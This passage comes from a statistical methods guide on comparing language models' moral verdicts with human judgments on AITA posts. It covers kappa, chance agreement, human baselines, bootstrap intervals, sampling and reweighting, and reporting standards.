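Researchers should choose where to cut the scale before they see any model's ratings, based on the question and the scale's wording. Sometimes the wording allows more than one cut. The scale in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* runs from "not at all wrong" through "not too wrong" and "somewhat wrong" to "very wrong" and beyond. Someone who thinks an act is "not too wrong" might mean that it is acceptable or that it is a minor wrong, so a cut on either side of that label is defensible. In that case it is better to choose one cut for the main analysis and announce the other as a check.

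The same cutoff should normally apply to people's ratings and the model's. Cutting each set at its own median would make their rates of "wrong" about equal, which is useful for testing whether they rank cases alike but hides any difference in severity. The all-or-nothing model has no sensible median cut, since its ratings take only two values and 60% of them are 5s.

A five-point scale can be cut in only four places, so reporting every cut takes little space. For each cut, a paper should give the prevalence, both kinds of mismatch and kappa. If the researcher leaves out middle cases, the paper should state how many and also give the results with them included, using the same cut.

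A paper should report the ordered analysis even when its main question has a yes-or-no answer. Linear-weighted kappa fits well alongside the two-category results because it is the average of the kappas from the different cuts. A paper that uses quadratic weights should say so, since the same ratings can give a weighted kappa of 0.67 or 0.86 depending on the weights. A paper that reports a correlation should also give the difference between the model's average rating and people's, and the share of cases where the two ratings are within one point, so that readers can see whether the model is consistently harsher or more extreme than people.

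A paper that merges verdicts should state the question the merge is meant to answer and where INFO or "No Verdict" goes. The full table of human verdicts by model verdicts is also worth publishing. It has 25 cells for five categories, and readers can use it to try any other cut or merge.

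## When raw accuracy overstates or understates agreement with people

A model that matches people's verdicts on 75% of AITA posts may have learned little more than that people find most posters not at fault, or it may agree with people as often as they agree with one another. To tell which, a reader needs to know how many matches the verdict rates alone would produce and how often people agree with each other.

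### Matches from verdict rates alone

The agreement expected from verdict rates is the chance term of Cohen's kappa. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, people gave NTA on 76.4% of posts and Claude Haiku on 86.9%. If Haiku's verdicts were unrelated to people's, both would give NTA on 0.764 × 0.869 = 66.4% of posts and YTA on 0.170 × 0.083 = 1.4%. The other three verdicts add about 0.1 points, for a total of 68%. For GPT-4, the total is 60%.

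Claude Haiku's 68% agreement with people was close to the lowest possible score. Haiku and people each chose NTA so often that they would have agreed on at least 63% of posts even if Haiku had disagreed with people as often as its verdict rates allowed.

These baselines can reverse a ranking. Suppose Haiku had matched people on 75% of posts and GPT-4 on 72%. Haiku would have the higher accuracy, but it would be only seven points above its baseline, while GPT-4 would be 12 points above. Kappa would be about 0.2 for Haiku and 0.3 for GPT-4. (These accuracies are invented, but the alphas in the paper also put GPT-4 ahead.)

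On a nearly balanced sample, expected agreement stays close to one half however often the model blames the poster, as it did with Cheng and colleagues' even split. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested 13 models on AITA posts, probably the same ones that Li and colleagues assembled. People blamed the poster in 53.6% of them. When the models worked entirely in English, they blamed the poster in 27.5% to 54.9% of cases, but expected agreement ranges only from 48% to 50%.

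### Easy cases and familiar ones

Like dropping the middle ratings, removing contested cases raises accuracy. Suppose half the posts in a sample are clear and half are contested, and a model matches people's verdict on 98% of the clear ones and 82% of the contested ones. Its accuracy is 90% on the whole sample and 98% on the clear posts alone. Real models also have trouble with contested cases. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often settled on a single verdict for dilemmas that split people almost evenly.

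A rule for combining labels can unintentionally remove contested cases. Skorski and Landowska criticize an earlier comparison for using a strict majority rule that kept only the less ambiguous texts. That comparison had found models better than people at detecting moral values in text.

Raw accuracy can understate agreement with people when a dataset keeps contested cases but gives each a single label. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* describes a post by someone who called a friend fat after the friend called them a twig. Commenters blamed the poster by 54% to 46%. A model that cleared the poster would be marked wrong, although nearly half the commenters agreed with it. Moreover, 90% of the comments clearing the poster expressed certainty, compared with 39% of those assigning blame.

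A model may also have read the verdicts during training. *Scruples* (2020) contains 32,766 AITA accounts, with a median of eight human judgments each, from posts made between November 2018 and April 2019. Any recent model could have seen those threads. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts that they believed were too recent to be in their models' training data. Russo and colleagues had a model rewrite each post without its Reddit framing, then kept only the 7.2% that the same model never recognized as AITA material. Neither precaution is perfect, but high accuracy on old, unaltered posts is hard to interpret.

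### One model against three human references

Accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is, because people disagree with each other. Suppose a large panel would settle on one verdict for every case. One person matches this consensus on 85% of cases and a model matches it on 90%, and their errors are independent. ("Error" here means only a departure from the consensus.) With two possible verdicts, the model and the person match when both follow the consensus or both depart from it:

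0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78

By the same reasoning, two people match on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases. The table adds the majority vote of three people as a third reference, and an ideal model that always gives the consensus verdict. The kappas in brackets assume that the consensus verdict is blame for 18% of posters and that errors are equally likely for either verdict.

| Human reference | Model | Another person | Ideal model |
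|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of a large panel | 90% (0.70) | 85% (0.58) | 100% (1.00) |
| Majority of three people | 85% (0.58) | 81% (0.49) | 94% (0.81) |
| One person | 78% (0.43) | 74.5% (0.36) | 85% (0.58) |

The model is the same in every row, but its kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.43 as the reference gets noisier. A kappa of 0.43 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but it is higher than the 0.36 that two people reach with each other. Even the ideal model would have a kappa of only 0.58 with one person.

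A majority vote cancels some individual errors, so a model usually agrees better with a majority than with one person. This makes it easy to exaggerate a model's lead over people. The model agrees with the majority of three people 85% of the time, while two people agree with each other 74.5% of the time, a difference of more than ten points. When the model and a person are compared with the same reference, the model's lead is about four points.

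The opposite mistake is to score each person against a majority that includes their own vote. In this example, people would match that majority in 87% of cases, more than the model's 85%, even though the model is closer to the consensus than they are.

*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) reports figures from real annotators, though they matched images with captions rather than judging morals. OpenAI's o3 had a kappa of 0.65 with the annotators' majority label, within the range of 0.64 to 0.68 between pairs of annotators. Its kappa with each individual annotator was lower, at 0.57 to 0.61. So o3 seems as good as a person when compared with the majority label, but slightly worse when compared with individual annotators.

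### When the model and people make the same errors

These calculations depend on independent errors. For two verdicts, the general formula is:

raw agreement = 1 − model's error rate − person's error rate + 2 × share of cases where both err

If there are two possible verdicts, and a model errs against the consensus on 10% of cases and a person on 15%, they agree with each other on 78% of cases when their errors are independent. They agree on 75% if they never err on the same case, and on 95% if the person also errs on every case the model gets wrong. Their accuracy against the consensus therefore doesn't determine how often they agree.

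If some cases are harder for everyone, all the figures rise but the comparison changes little. In the earlier sample of clear and contested posts, if people follow the consensus on 95% of the clear ones and 75% of the contested ones, their average is still 85%. Two people then match on 76.5% of posts and the model matches a person on about 80%, so the model's lead is close to the original one.

A model whose errors fall on close cases can agree with individuals more often than they agree with each other, yet match the consensus less often than a typical person does. Suppose a fifth of cases split people 60 to 40, and on the others about 91% of people side with the consensus. A model that takes the minority side in every close case and the consensus side in the rest matches the consensus on 80% of cases, compared with 85% for a typical person. But it matches a randomly chosen person on 81%,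 while two people match on only 78%. Its errors reduce its agreement with individuals only slightly because 40% of people also take the minority side in each close case.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, acknowledge that their test of whether a model can replace human annotators can't detect errors that the model shares with people. When they simulated a bias that pulled people and the model towards the same wrong answer, the test still rarely accepted a model that was noisier than people. This result is reassuring about simple shared biases, but less so about a model that follows a large minority. Scoring against the consensus as well as against individuals would expose such a model, if the panel is large enough to identify the consensus.

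### Setting up the human comparison

The basic benchmark is how much people agree with each other on the same cases, given the same verdicts and instructions as the model and measured with the same coefficient. The model should be compared with each person separately and the results averaged. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) did this for 54 models that graded answers to factual questions. Three annotators had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other, and the best models had about the same average kappa with them.

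Han and colleagues measured each model's distance from the human average in standard deviations. On this measure, Mixtral 8x22B was "super-consistent" with a kappa of 0.813, while GPT-4.5 was "human-like" with 0.806. This seems too precise, because three annotators give only three pairwise kappas, which are too few to estimate well how much agreement between people varies.

Human agreement also depends on how researchers prepare the annotators. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified political texts themselves and did not discuss difficult cases, because discussion would have given them information that the 13 models lacked. They also found that clarifying a vague set of instructions increased agreement among people and between people and models. Low human agreement may therefore reflect poor instructions, which would make it too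 easy a benchmark for models.

#### Leaving one person out

With a panel of at least three people, each can take a turn as the model's rival. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proceed as follows:

1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each case, find the share of the remaining annotators whom the model matches and the share whom the excluded annotator matches.
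3. Credit the case to whichever has the higher share, or to both if they tie.
4. Test whether the model's credit rate exceeds the annotator's, after subtracting an allowance from the annotator's rate because human labels cost more.
5. Repeat for every annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For three people and the model in the earlier example, the model would receive credit on 94% of cases and the excluded person on 90%. Both rates are high because 84% of cases are ties, which give credit to both. Skewed verdicts produce so many ties that a judge that always gives the same verdict could also pass, given a few hundred cases and the ten-point allowance suggested for crowd workers. Calderon and colleagues propose a variant for unbalanced labels, which a researcher with AITA data would need.

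*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) shows how large the difference can be. Crowd workers rated 900 replies from AI assistants, with about five ratings per reply. On average, a worker's ratings had an alpha of 0.32 with the mean of the other workers' ratings, while o3's ratings had an alpha of 0.58 with the mean of all the workers' ratings. The mean used for o3 was slightly less noisy because it included one more rating, but that can't explain most of the gap.

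Leave-one-out agreement measures how well a typical person does, not how well a perfect model could do. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) estimates both, using the reliability of the panel's average rating for the second. In the table of references, the limits against a majority of three are 81% for a typical person and 94% for a perfect model, so the model's 85% is better than a person's score but well below the maximum.

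For average ratings, researchers can estimate the higher limit by splitting the respondents in half and correlating the two halves' averages. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) does this for surveys of everyday norms in different societies. Even perfect predictions of every society's true average would correlate at only 0.90 with the surveyed averages, because about a fifth of the variation between societies was sampling noise.

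#### Scoring against the spread of verdicts

Russo and colleagues compare the human and model shares of each verdict, a measure that rewards different behavior from raw agreement. Suppose 70% of people blame a poster. A model that always blames this poster matches a random person's verdict 70% of the time. A model that blames the poster in 70% of its answers represents the split correctly, but it matches a random person's verdict only 58% of the time, as often as two random people match each other.

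The difference between the two shares also needs baselines. Russo and colleagues' dilemmas had 32 human judgments each on average. Even if a model had the same odds of each verdict as people do, the shares in 32 answers from each would differ by about 0.10 on an evenly split dilemma and about 0.04 on one that splits 95 to 5. The GPT models' difference of 0.34 on the most contested dilemmas is far more than sampling alone would produce, but less than the roughly 0.5 for a model that always gave the same answer. A model that chose verdicts at random with equal odds would score very well on these dilemmas but very badly on the clear ones, so the results should cover the full range of consensus.

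Combining several models gave a slightly smaller difference than using one, 0.22 on average compared with 0.25 for the GPT models. Sachdeva and van Nuenen similarly found that when more of the seven older models they tested chose NTA for a post, a larger share of commenters had chosen it.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also keeps the shares, but treats the pooled answers of its 132 survey participants as those of a single respondent. This makes it easier to compare a model's probabilities with people's. But the pooled respondent is not a typical person, and a model that resembles it may not resemble any of the participants.

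### Two studies with human and model figures

In the study by Machidon and colleagues, pairs of people gave the same label 88.1% of the time, and the three frontier models matched the majority label 88.3% to 88.9% of the time. The kappas look much further apart, at 0.755 for people and 0.849 to 0.857 for the models.

The gap between the models' kappas and the human kappa is probably an artifact. Raw agreement and kappa together imply a chance agreement of 0.51 for people and 0.22 for the models. Each item had two possible answers, so chance agreement should be at least 0.5 unless the two sides leaned towards opposite answers. A likely explanation is that the models' kappas were calculated by pooling the answers from all five tasks into one list of categories, as if a model might answer "option A" to a question about an excuse. With the same chance agreement as people, the models' kappas would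 be 0.76 to 0.77, almost identical to the human figure.

The published figures compare models with the majority verdict but compare people with each other. If every item had three labels, people were unanimous on about 82% of items, and a frontier model's average agreement with one person must be between 82% and 90%. The agreement between people, 88.1%, falls inside that range, so the published figures can't show whether a model agrees with a person more often than another person does.

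The study does compare like with like for the reasons behind the labels. The figures for principles are overlaps between sets of reasons, and the other figures are raw agreement. The model–person column combines frontier models and smaller open models.

| Reasons compared | Two people | Model and person | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
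| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Status of the excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Grounds for a claim of justice | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

An overlap of 0.35 is a less serious failure than it sounds, because two people reach only 0.42. The models agree with people less than people agree with each other in every row, but most of the gap between their overlap and 1 is disagreement that also exists among people.

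Omar and colleagues' data include 300 items from *Scruples*. For each item, they draw three human judgments, replace one with a model's, and compare alpha for the two panels over many resamples. The model passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

A panel of two people and a model contains three pairs, two of which include the model. If the panel's alpha is roughly the average over its pairs, we can estimate the alpha between the model and one person. The last column gives these estimates, which are not in the paper.

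| Third member of the panel | Alpha of the panel | Approximate alpha with one person |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.08 | −0.07 |

GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with people on these posts about as well as they agreed with each other, although its alpha of 0.40 would make it look like a poor judge without the human row for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people better. It may have given the common verdict more consistently than individuals do, as in the 70-to-30 example, and it may have seen some of the threads in training. For researchers who want to preserve the variety of human opinion, Omar and colleagues offer a version of the test that also fails models that raise agreement too much.

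Human judgments are a useful benchmark only if people agree with each other to some extent. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a model answering at random could pass the test once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and they recommend using it only when alpha is above 0.2. Galarnyk and colleagues report an alpha of −0.03 among the people who judged their 400 social rules. Almost any model would reach that level, so reaching it would not be evidence in a model's favor.

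### Whether the public is the right target

One might object that a model shouldn't try to match a public that is divided or unrepresentative. AITA commenters are self-selected, and their majority can be wrong or unkind. Galarnyk and colleagues' annotators all lived in the United States, and the models' answers were closest to those of younger and better-off people. A majority label can also agree poorly with individual annotators. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), the majority label for whether a text expressed disgust had a kappa below 0.3 with 27 of the 82 annotators.

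The usual reply is that agreement is a descriptive measure, so researchers can study it without believing that the people are right. This seems correct, and it means that a low score is not in itself a moral failing. A model with better moral judgment than Reddit's would lose points each time it correctly disagreed with Reddit's verdict.

The reply is not enough when a developer trains a model to raise its agreement, or when a paper presents the score as moral competence. Those uses also require a justification for the choice of people. Measuring agreement separately for different groups partly addresses this. On a set of conversations rated for safety, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test against all annotators together, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

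Separate results show whose verdicts a model follows, but not whose it should follow. Omar and colleagues could check their test against the correct labels for a set of photographs with known contents. None of the 36 combinations of model and prompt that were less accurate than people passed the test, and eight of the nine others did. Moral verdicts have no correct labels to check against. The *HumanAgencyBench* researchers read cases where o3 and the crowd workers disagreed, and they tended to side with o3. A similar check on AITA posts would mainly add the researchers' own moral opinions to the comparison.

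## Sampling cases, stating uncertainty and reporting the result

A model's hit rate on blamed posters, the share of them it also blames, depends only on the posts where people blamed the poster. If such posts are rare, even a large sample can contain few of them. A random sample of 200 posts contains about 36 if people blame 18% of posters, but only about 10 if they blame 5%.

### How many cases to collect

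Suppose a researcher expects a model to blame about 64% of the posters whom people blame, as the majority vote did in Li and colleagues' study, and wants a 95% confidence interval of ten points either side. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.) The number of blamed posters needed is:

1.96² × 0.64 × (1 − 0.64) / 0.10² = 88.5, or 89 posters

Halving the margin takes four times as many. The table converts these numbers into random posts.

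| Posters blamed by people | Random posts for ±10 points | Random posts for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 180 | 710 |
| 18% | 490 | 1,970 |
| 5% | 1,780 | 7,100 |

These are averages, and an unlucky sample of 490 posts might contain only 75 blamed posters. A researcher who already has the human verdicts can avoid this by drawing posts until the sample contains 89 blamed posters. Asking the model about each post ten times does not help much, because it shows how stable the model's verdicts are on those posts, not how it would judge others.

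The sample size for the human benchmark must also be chosen, and adding annotators can reduce the number of cases needed. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, calculate how many fetal heart traces obstetricians would have to classify to estimate raw agreement of 80% to within five percentage points. If 35% of the traces are abnormal, three obstetricians would need 144 traces and eight would need 95.

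### A standard error for kappa

Jacob Cohen gave a simple standard error for kappa, where N is the number of cases:

standard error = √[raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / N] / (1 − chance agreement)

The 95% interval is kappa plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Skew widens the interval because it raises chance agreement, which shrinks the standard error's denominator. The table shows this effect for 200 posts at the majority vote's hit rates. It also gives a second standard error from the delta method, which Vanbelle and colleagues recommend.

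| Posters blamed by people | Kappa | Standard error, Cohen | Standard error, delta method | Posts for ±0.10 (delta method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% (as in the 813-post table) | 0.53 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 250 |
| 18% | 0.52 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 460 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 0.136 | 0.105 | 840 |

Cohen's formula treats chance agreement as fixed, although another sample would give a different value. When blame is rare, a sample with more mismatches also has more YTA verdicts, which raises the disagreement expected by chance. The two changes partly cancel in kappa, so Cohen's formula overstates the uncertainty in the last row. Even the smaller standard error gives an interval of 0.11 to 0.52. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that the delta method is less reliable with two raters and fewer than 30 cases, or when agreement is above 0.90. The same caution probably applies to a sample with ten blamed posters.

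Kilem Gwet's company, AgreeStat, argues in *Cohen's Kappa Paradoxes Make Sample Size Calculation Impossible* that no sample size can guarantee a precise kappa. It says that for any number of cases, some pattern of ratings by two raters will give a standard error above 0.31. This happens, for example, when both raters blame one post, disagree on another and clear all the rest. Kappa is then about 0.67 and its standard error about 0.31, whether the sample has 200 posts or 200,000.

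The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow for a study whose prevalence is roughly known. If people blame 5% of posters, quadrupling the number of posts roughly quadruples the number of blamed posters and halves the standard error. AgreeStat suggests using AC1 instead, which would have a tiny standard error in that two-post pattern, but only because nearly every verdict is the common one. *Evaluation of Inter-Observer Reliability of Animal Welfare Indicators* similarly prefers coefficients that have narrow intervals and stay close to raw agreement, although raw agreement itself would best meet the second criterion.

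### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, so it works for any coefficient:

1. Draw as many posts as the sample contains, with replacement. Some posts will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the verdicts on each post together.
3. Recompute the coefficient, including its chance term.
4. Repeat about 5,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

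*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) tested this procedure for alpha and Fleiss' kappa, a version of Scott's pi for several raters. The study simulated 81 situations with 50 to 200 cases and three to ten raters. The intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, most reliably with 200 cases.

Other methods did much worse. Krippendorff's bootstrap for alpha draws from the coincidence table without tracking which verdicts belong to the same case, and it holds expected disagreement fixed. With 100 cases, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only 60% of the time. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) also finds that the customary bootstrap performs well at low values of alpha but degrades quickly as alpha rises. A widely used macro for SAS and SPSS follows Krippendorff's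 procedure, so a paper should state which bootstrap it used.

Some software also prints a standard error for Fleiss' kappa that is valid only for testing whether agreement is zero. In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, Gwet (2020) simulated seven raters whose true kappa was 0.56. The 95% confidence intervals based on that standard error contained the true value in only 56% to 60% of samples, and larger samples did not improve this coverage.

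If a dataset contains several versions of a post, the researcher should resample the original posts and keep each post's versions together. Sharma and colleagues' posts, each rewritten with different genders, would need to be resampled this way. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) similarly resamples whole app reviews, keeping each review's passages and all three annotators' votes together.

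#### Resamples without a rare verdict

A resample may contain no post with a YTA verdict from either side, which leaves kappa undefined. If *k* posts in the original sample have such a verdict, this happens in about 37% of resamples when *k* is 1, 5% when it is 3, and 0.7% when it is 5.

Software may drop these resamples or count them as 0 or 1. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017), where the same problem arises with ratios of probabilities, finds no clear justification for dropping them but suggests that doing so may do little harm if they are rare. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a study of models that extract clauses from contracts, reports how many resamples were usable. This count is worth reporting because many unusable resamples are a sign that the data contain too few rare verdicts.

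Two reviewers checked the coherence of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 100 edited dilemmas, with a kappa of 0.32. Reviewer 1 flagged one dilemma, and reviewer 2 flagged that one and four others. Fewer than 1% of bootstrap resamples would miss all five, but 37% would miss the one that both reviewers flagged, which makes kappa zero. The 95% interval would run from 0 to about 0.8.

The bootstrap also fails when a model makes no errors of a given kind. If a model blames all ten posters whom people blamed, every resample has a hit rate of 100%, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that the CUAD study uses for such cases, runs from 72% to 100%.

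All these intervals reflect the uncertainty from sampling posts. They leave out the effects of the prompt, which changed GPT-4o's verdicts on hundreds of posts in Cheng and colleagues' study.

### Comparing two models on the same cases

When two models judge the same posts, comparing their separate intervals discards information. Suppose model A matches people on 780 of 1,000 posts and model B on 750. Their intervals, 75% to 81% and 72% to 78%, overlap. If the models had judged different posts, the interval for the three-point difference would run from about −0.7 to 6.7 points.

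But the models probably find many of the same posts difficult. Suppose only A matches people on 65 posts and only B does on 35. The other 900 posts don't help show which model is better, and the interval for the difference is about 1 to 5 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Li and colleagues used to compare two kinds of mismatch, can also compare 65 with 35 (χ² = 9.0, p = .003).

To compare two models' kappas, the researcher repeatedly draws a set of posts, computes both kappas on it, and records the difference. The percentiles of those differences give the interval. *Towards Automated Recommendation of Steady-State Detection Algorithms for Software Performance Benchmarks* (2026) uses this paired method for the gain in accuracy of one system over another.

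### Sampling extra cases of the rare verdict

If human verdicts already exist, a researcher can sample more posts with the rare verdict. Out of 400 random posts from a forum where users blame 18% of posters, about 72 would be YTA, and the model's hit rate on them would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 200 YTA and 200 NTA posts, the margin falls to under 7 points.

The hit rates from such an enriched sample also apply to the forum. Raw agreement and kappa do not, because they describe the even mix that the researcher created. To reweight them:

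1. Compute the model's hit rate on YTA posts, *h*, and on NTA posts, *s*.
2. Find the natural prevalence of YTA, *p*, in the collection that the posts came from, after applying the same exclusions.
3. Fill in a new table. The four cells are *ph* (both YTA), *p*(1 − *h*) (only people say YTA), (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) (only the model does) and (1 − *p*)*s* (both NTA).
4. Compute raw agreement, kappa and any other figures from the new table.
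5. For an interval, resample the YTA and NTA posts separately and repeat the steps for each resample. If *p* is itself an estimate from a small sample, vary it too.

YTA has a natural prevalence of 18% in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's posts. At that prevalence and Li and colleagues' hit rates, the new table has 115 posts per thousand that people and the model both judge YTA and 738 that both judge NTA. Another 65 are YTA to people but NTA to the model, and 82 are the reverse. Raw agreement is therefore 0.85 and kappa is 0.52, as found earlier. Software that accepts weights gives the same result if each YTA post in the 813 is weighted by 0.18/0.530 = 0.34 and each NTA post by 0.82/0.470 = 1.75.

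Enrichment can also make the reweighted kappa more precise. At 5% prevalence, its standard error would be about 0.05 with 200 posts of each verdict, compared with 0.07 for 400 random posts. About nine tenths of the remaining uncertainty comes from the NTA posts. They make up 95% of the population, so a small change in how often the model blames their posters has a large effect on kappa. Collecting hundreds of YTA posts and only a few NTA ones would therefore be a mistake.

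#### Choosing cases by the human verdict alone

Reweighting by human verdict works only if the researcher chose posts by that verdict alone and at random within each verdict. Running the model first to find likely YTA posts breaks this condition. Suppose a researcher starts with the thousand posts above, takes all 197 that the model blamed, and adds 197 at random from the 803 it cleared. The model would appear to match the human verdict on 88% of YTA posts instead of 64%, and on 69% of NTA posts instead of 90%. Weights based on the human verdict can't correct these figures, but weighting each post by the inverse of its chance of selection would, though only if the researcher recorded those chances.

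Other filters can change the hit rates too. The reweighted kappa of 0.52 comes from Li and colleagues' popular, uncontested posts. Russo and colleagues found that models match people less well on divisive dilemmas, so this kappa is probably too high for the forum as a whole. Isley and colleagues' sample can't be reweighted, because it contains only blamed posters and gives no value for *s*.

### Why kappas from different datasets should not be ranked

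Kappa depends on how common each verdict is, so comparing kappas from different samples can rank two methods wrongly. Suppose one paper reports a kappa of 0.35 for Gemini 1.5 Flash on Cheng and colleagues' even split, and another reports 0.31 for Li and colleagues' majority vote on a forum that blames 5% of posters. At the same hit rates, the majority vote would have a higher kappa than Gemini on either sample, with 0.54 to Gemini's 0.35 on the even split and 0.31 to 0.07 on the forum.

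*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* concludes that researchers can't compare kappas between studies except in broad terms. Zapf and colleagues say more cautiously that such comparisons might not be possible. The cautious version seems right, because kappas can be compared between two studies with the same prevalence, the same verdicts and similar cases. When only the prevalence differs, reweighting both tables to the same prevalence makes the kappas comparable.

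Using a different coefficient doesn't remove the problem. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, held two raters' hit rates fixed, varied the prevalence, and found that every coefficient they studied changed. They recommend Bangdiwala's B, which was more stable than kappa. B is the sum of the squares of the two matching cells, divided by the sum, over both verdicts, of the row total times the column total. On the forum's natural mix, B would be 0.80 for the majority vote and 0.82 for a judge that clears everyone.

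### Landis and Koch's labels

Researchers often describe kappa in words using a table from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). The table labels values below 0 "poor" and divides the range from 0 to 1 into five bands of 0.20, labelled "slight", "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and "almost perfect". Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes by likelihood of multiple sclerosis.

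Even there, the labels do not fit the results well. Kappa is 0.208 for the 149 patients from Winnipeg, which falls in the gap between "slight", which ends at 0.20, and "fair", which starts at 0.21. For the 69 patients from New Orleans, kappa is 0.30, and the interval by Cohen's formula, about 0.14 to 0.46, spans three labels. In *EditPropBench* (2026), a test of whether models carry factual changes through a scientific manuscript, a Sonnet model and a human rater had a kappa of 0.41 on one question about 64 items. The interval of 0.11 to 0.68 covers every label from "slight" to "substantial".

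Gwet proposes using the highest label that the data support with 95% confidence, and *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices* applies this rule. Under it, the kappa of 0.31 from 200 posts at 5% prevalence would be only "slight". The rule accounts for sampling error, but the boundaries between labels remain just as arbitrary. Vanbelle and colleagues advise against the labels altogether, partly because how much agreement is acceptable depends on what the measurement is for. Agreement of 0.70 might be enough for a recreational runner's heart monitor but not for a medical one.

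Landis and Koch's labels are even less suitable for AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently from kappa. Wongpakaran and colleagues give an example in which the same diagnoses have a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). Even so, the manual for irrCAC, an R package for agreement coefficients, shows how to apply Landis and Koch's scale and two others to AC1.

The constant judge's score and the agreement between people on the same cases are more informative than any of these words.

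### What to report

James recommends reporting intervals, label prevalence, missing data and how the raters were assigned. For a comparison of moral verdicts, the following is usually enough:

- the full table of human verdicts by model verdicts, with the number of refusals, ties and excluded cases
- how often each side used each verdict, and the natural prevalence if the sample is enriched
- the name of the coefficient, and for alpha or weighted kappa the distance or weights
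- agreement on each verdict, including both hit rates
- agreement between people on the same cases, measured with the same coefficient
- a 95% interval for each main figure, and the method used to compute it
- where the researcher cut a graded scale, or which verdicts were merged

The paragraph below does this for Li and colleagues' table. Its intervals are newly calculated with the Wilson formula for percentages and the delta method for kappa.

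The comparison covers 847 top-rated AITA posts, excluding contested cases, and measures how often the majority vote of five language models matched the forum's official verdict. NAH counted as NTA. The vote produced no verdict on 34 posts. On the other 813, the models and the forum agreed on YTA for 276 posts and on NTA for 344. The models chose NTA on 155 posts that the forum judged YTA, and YTA on 38 that it judged NTA. Overall, the forum's verdict was YTA on 53.0% of posts and the models' was YTA on 38.6%. Raw agreement was 76.3% (95% interval 73% to 79%), compared with 53.0% for always answering YTA, and falls to 73.2% if the 34 posts count as mismatches. Cohen's kappa was 0.53 (0.48 to 0.59). The models matched 64% of the forum's YTA verdicts (59% to 68%) and 90% of its NTA verdicts (87% to 93%). Specific agreement was 0.74 on YTA and 0.78 on NTA. Reweighted to a mix with 18% YTA, kappa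 would be 0.52 (0.46 to 0.59) if the 64% and 90% match rates stayed the same. No figure is available for agreement between individual people on these posts, so the results cannot show whether the models agree with the forum as well as a person would.
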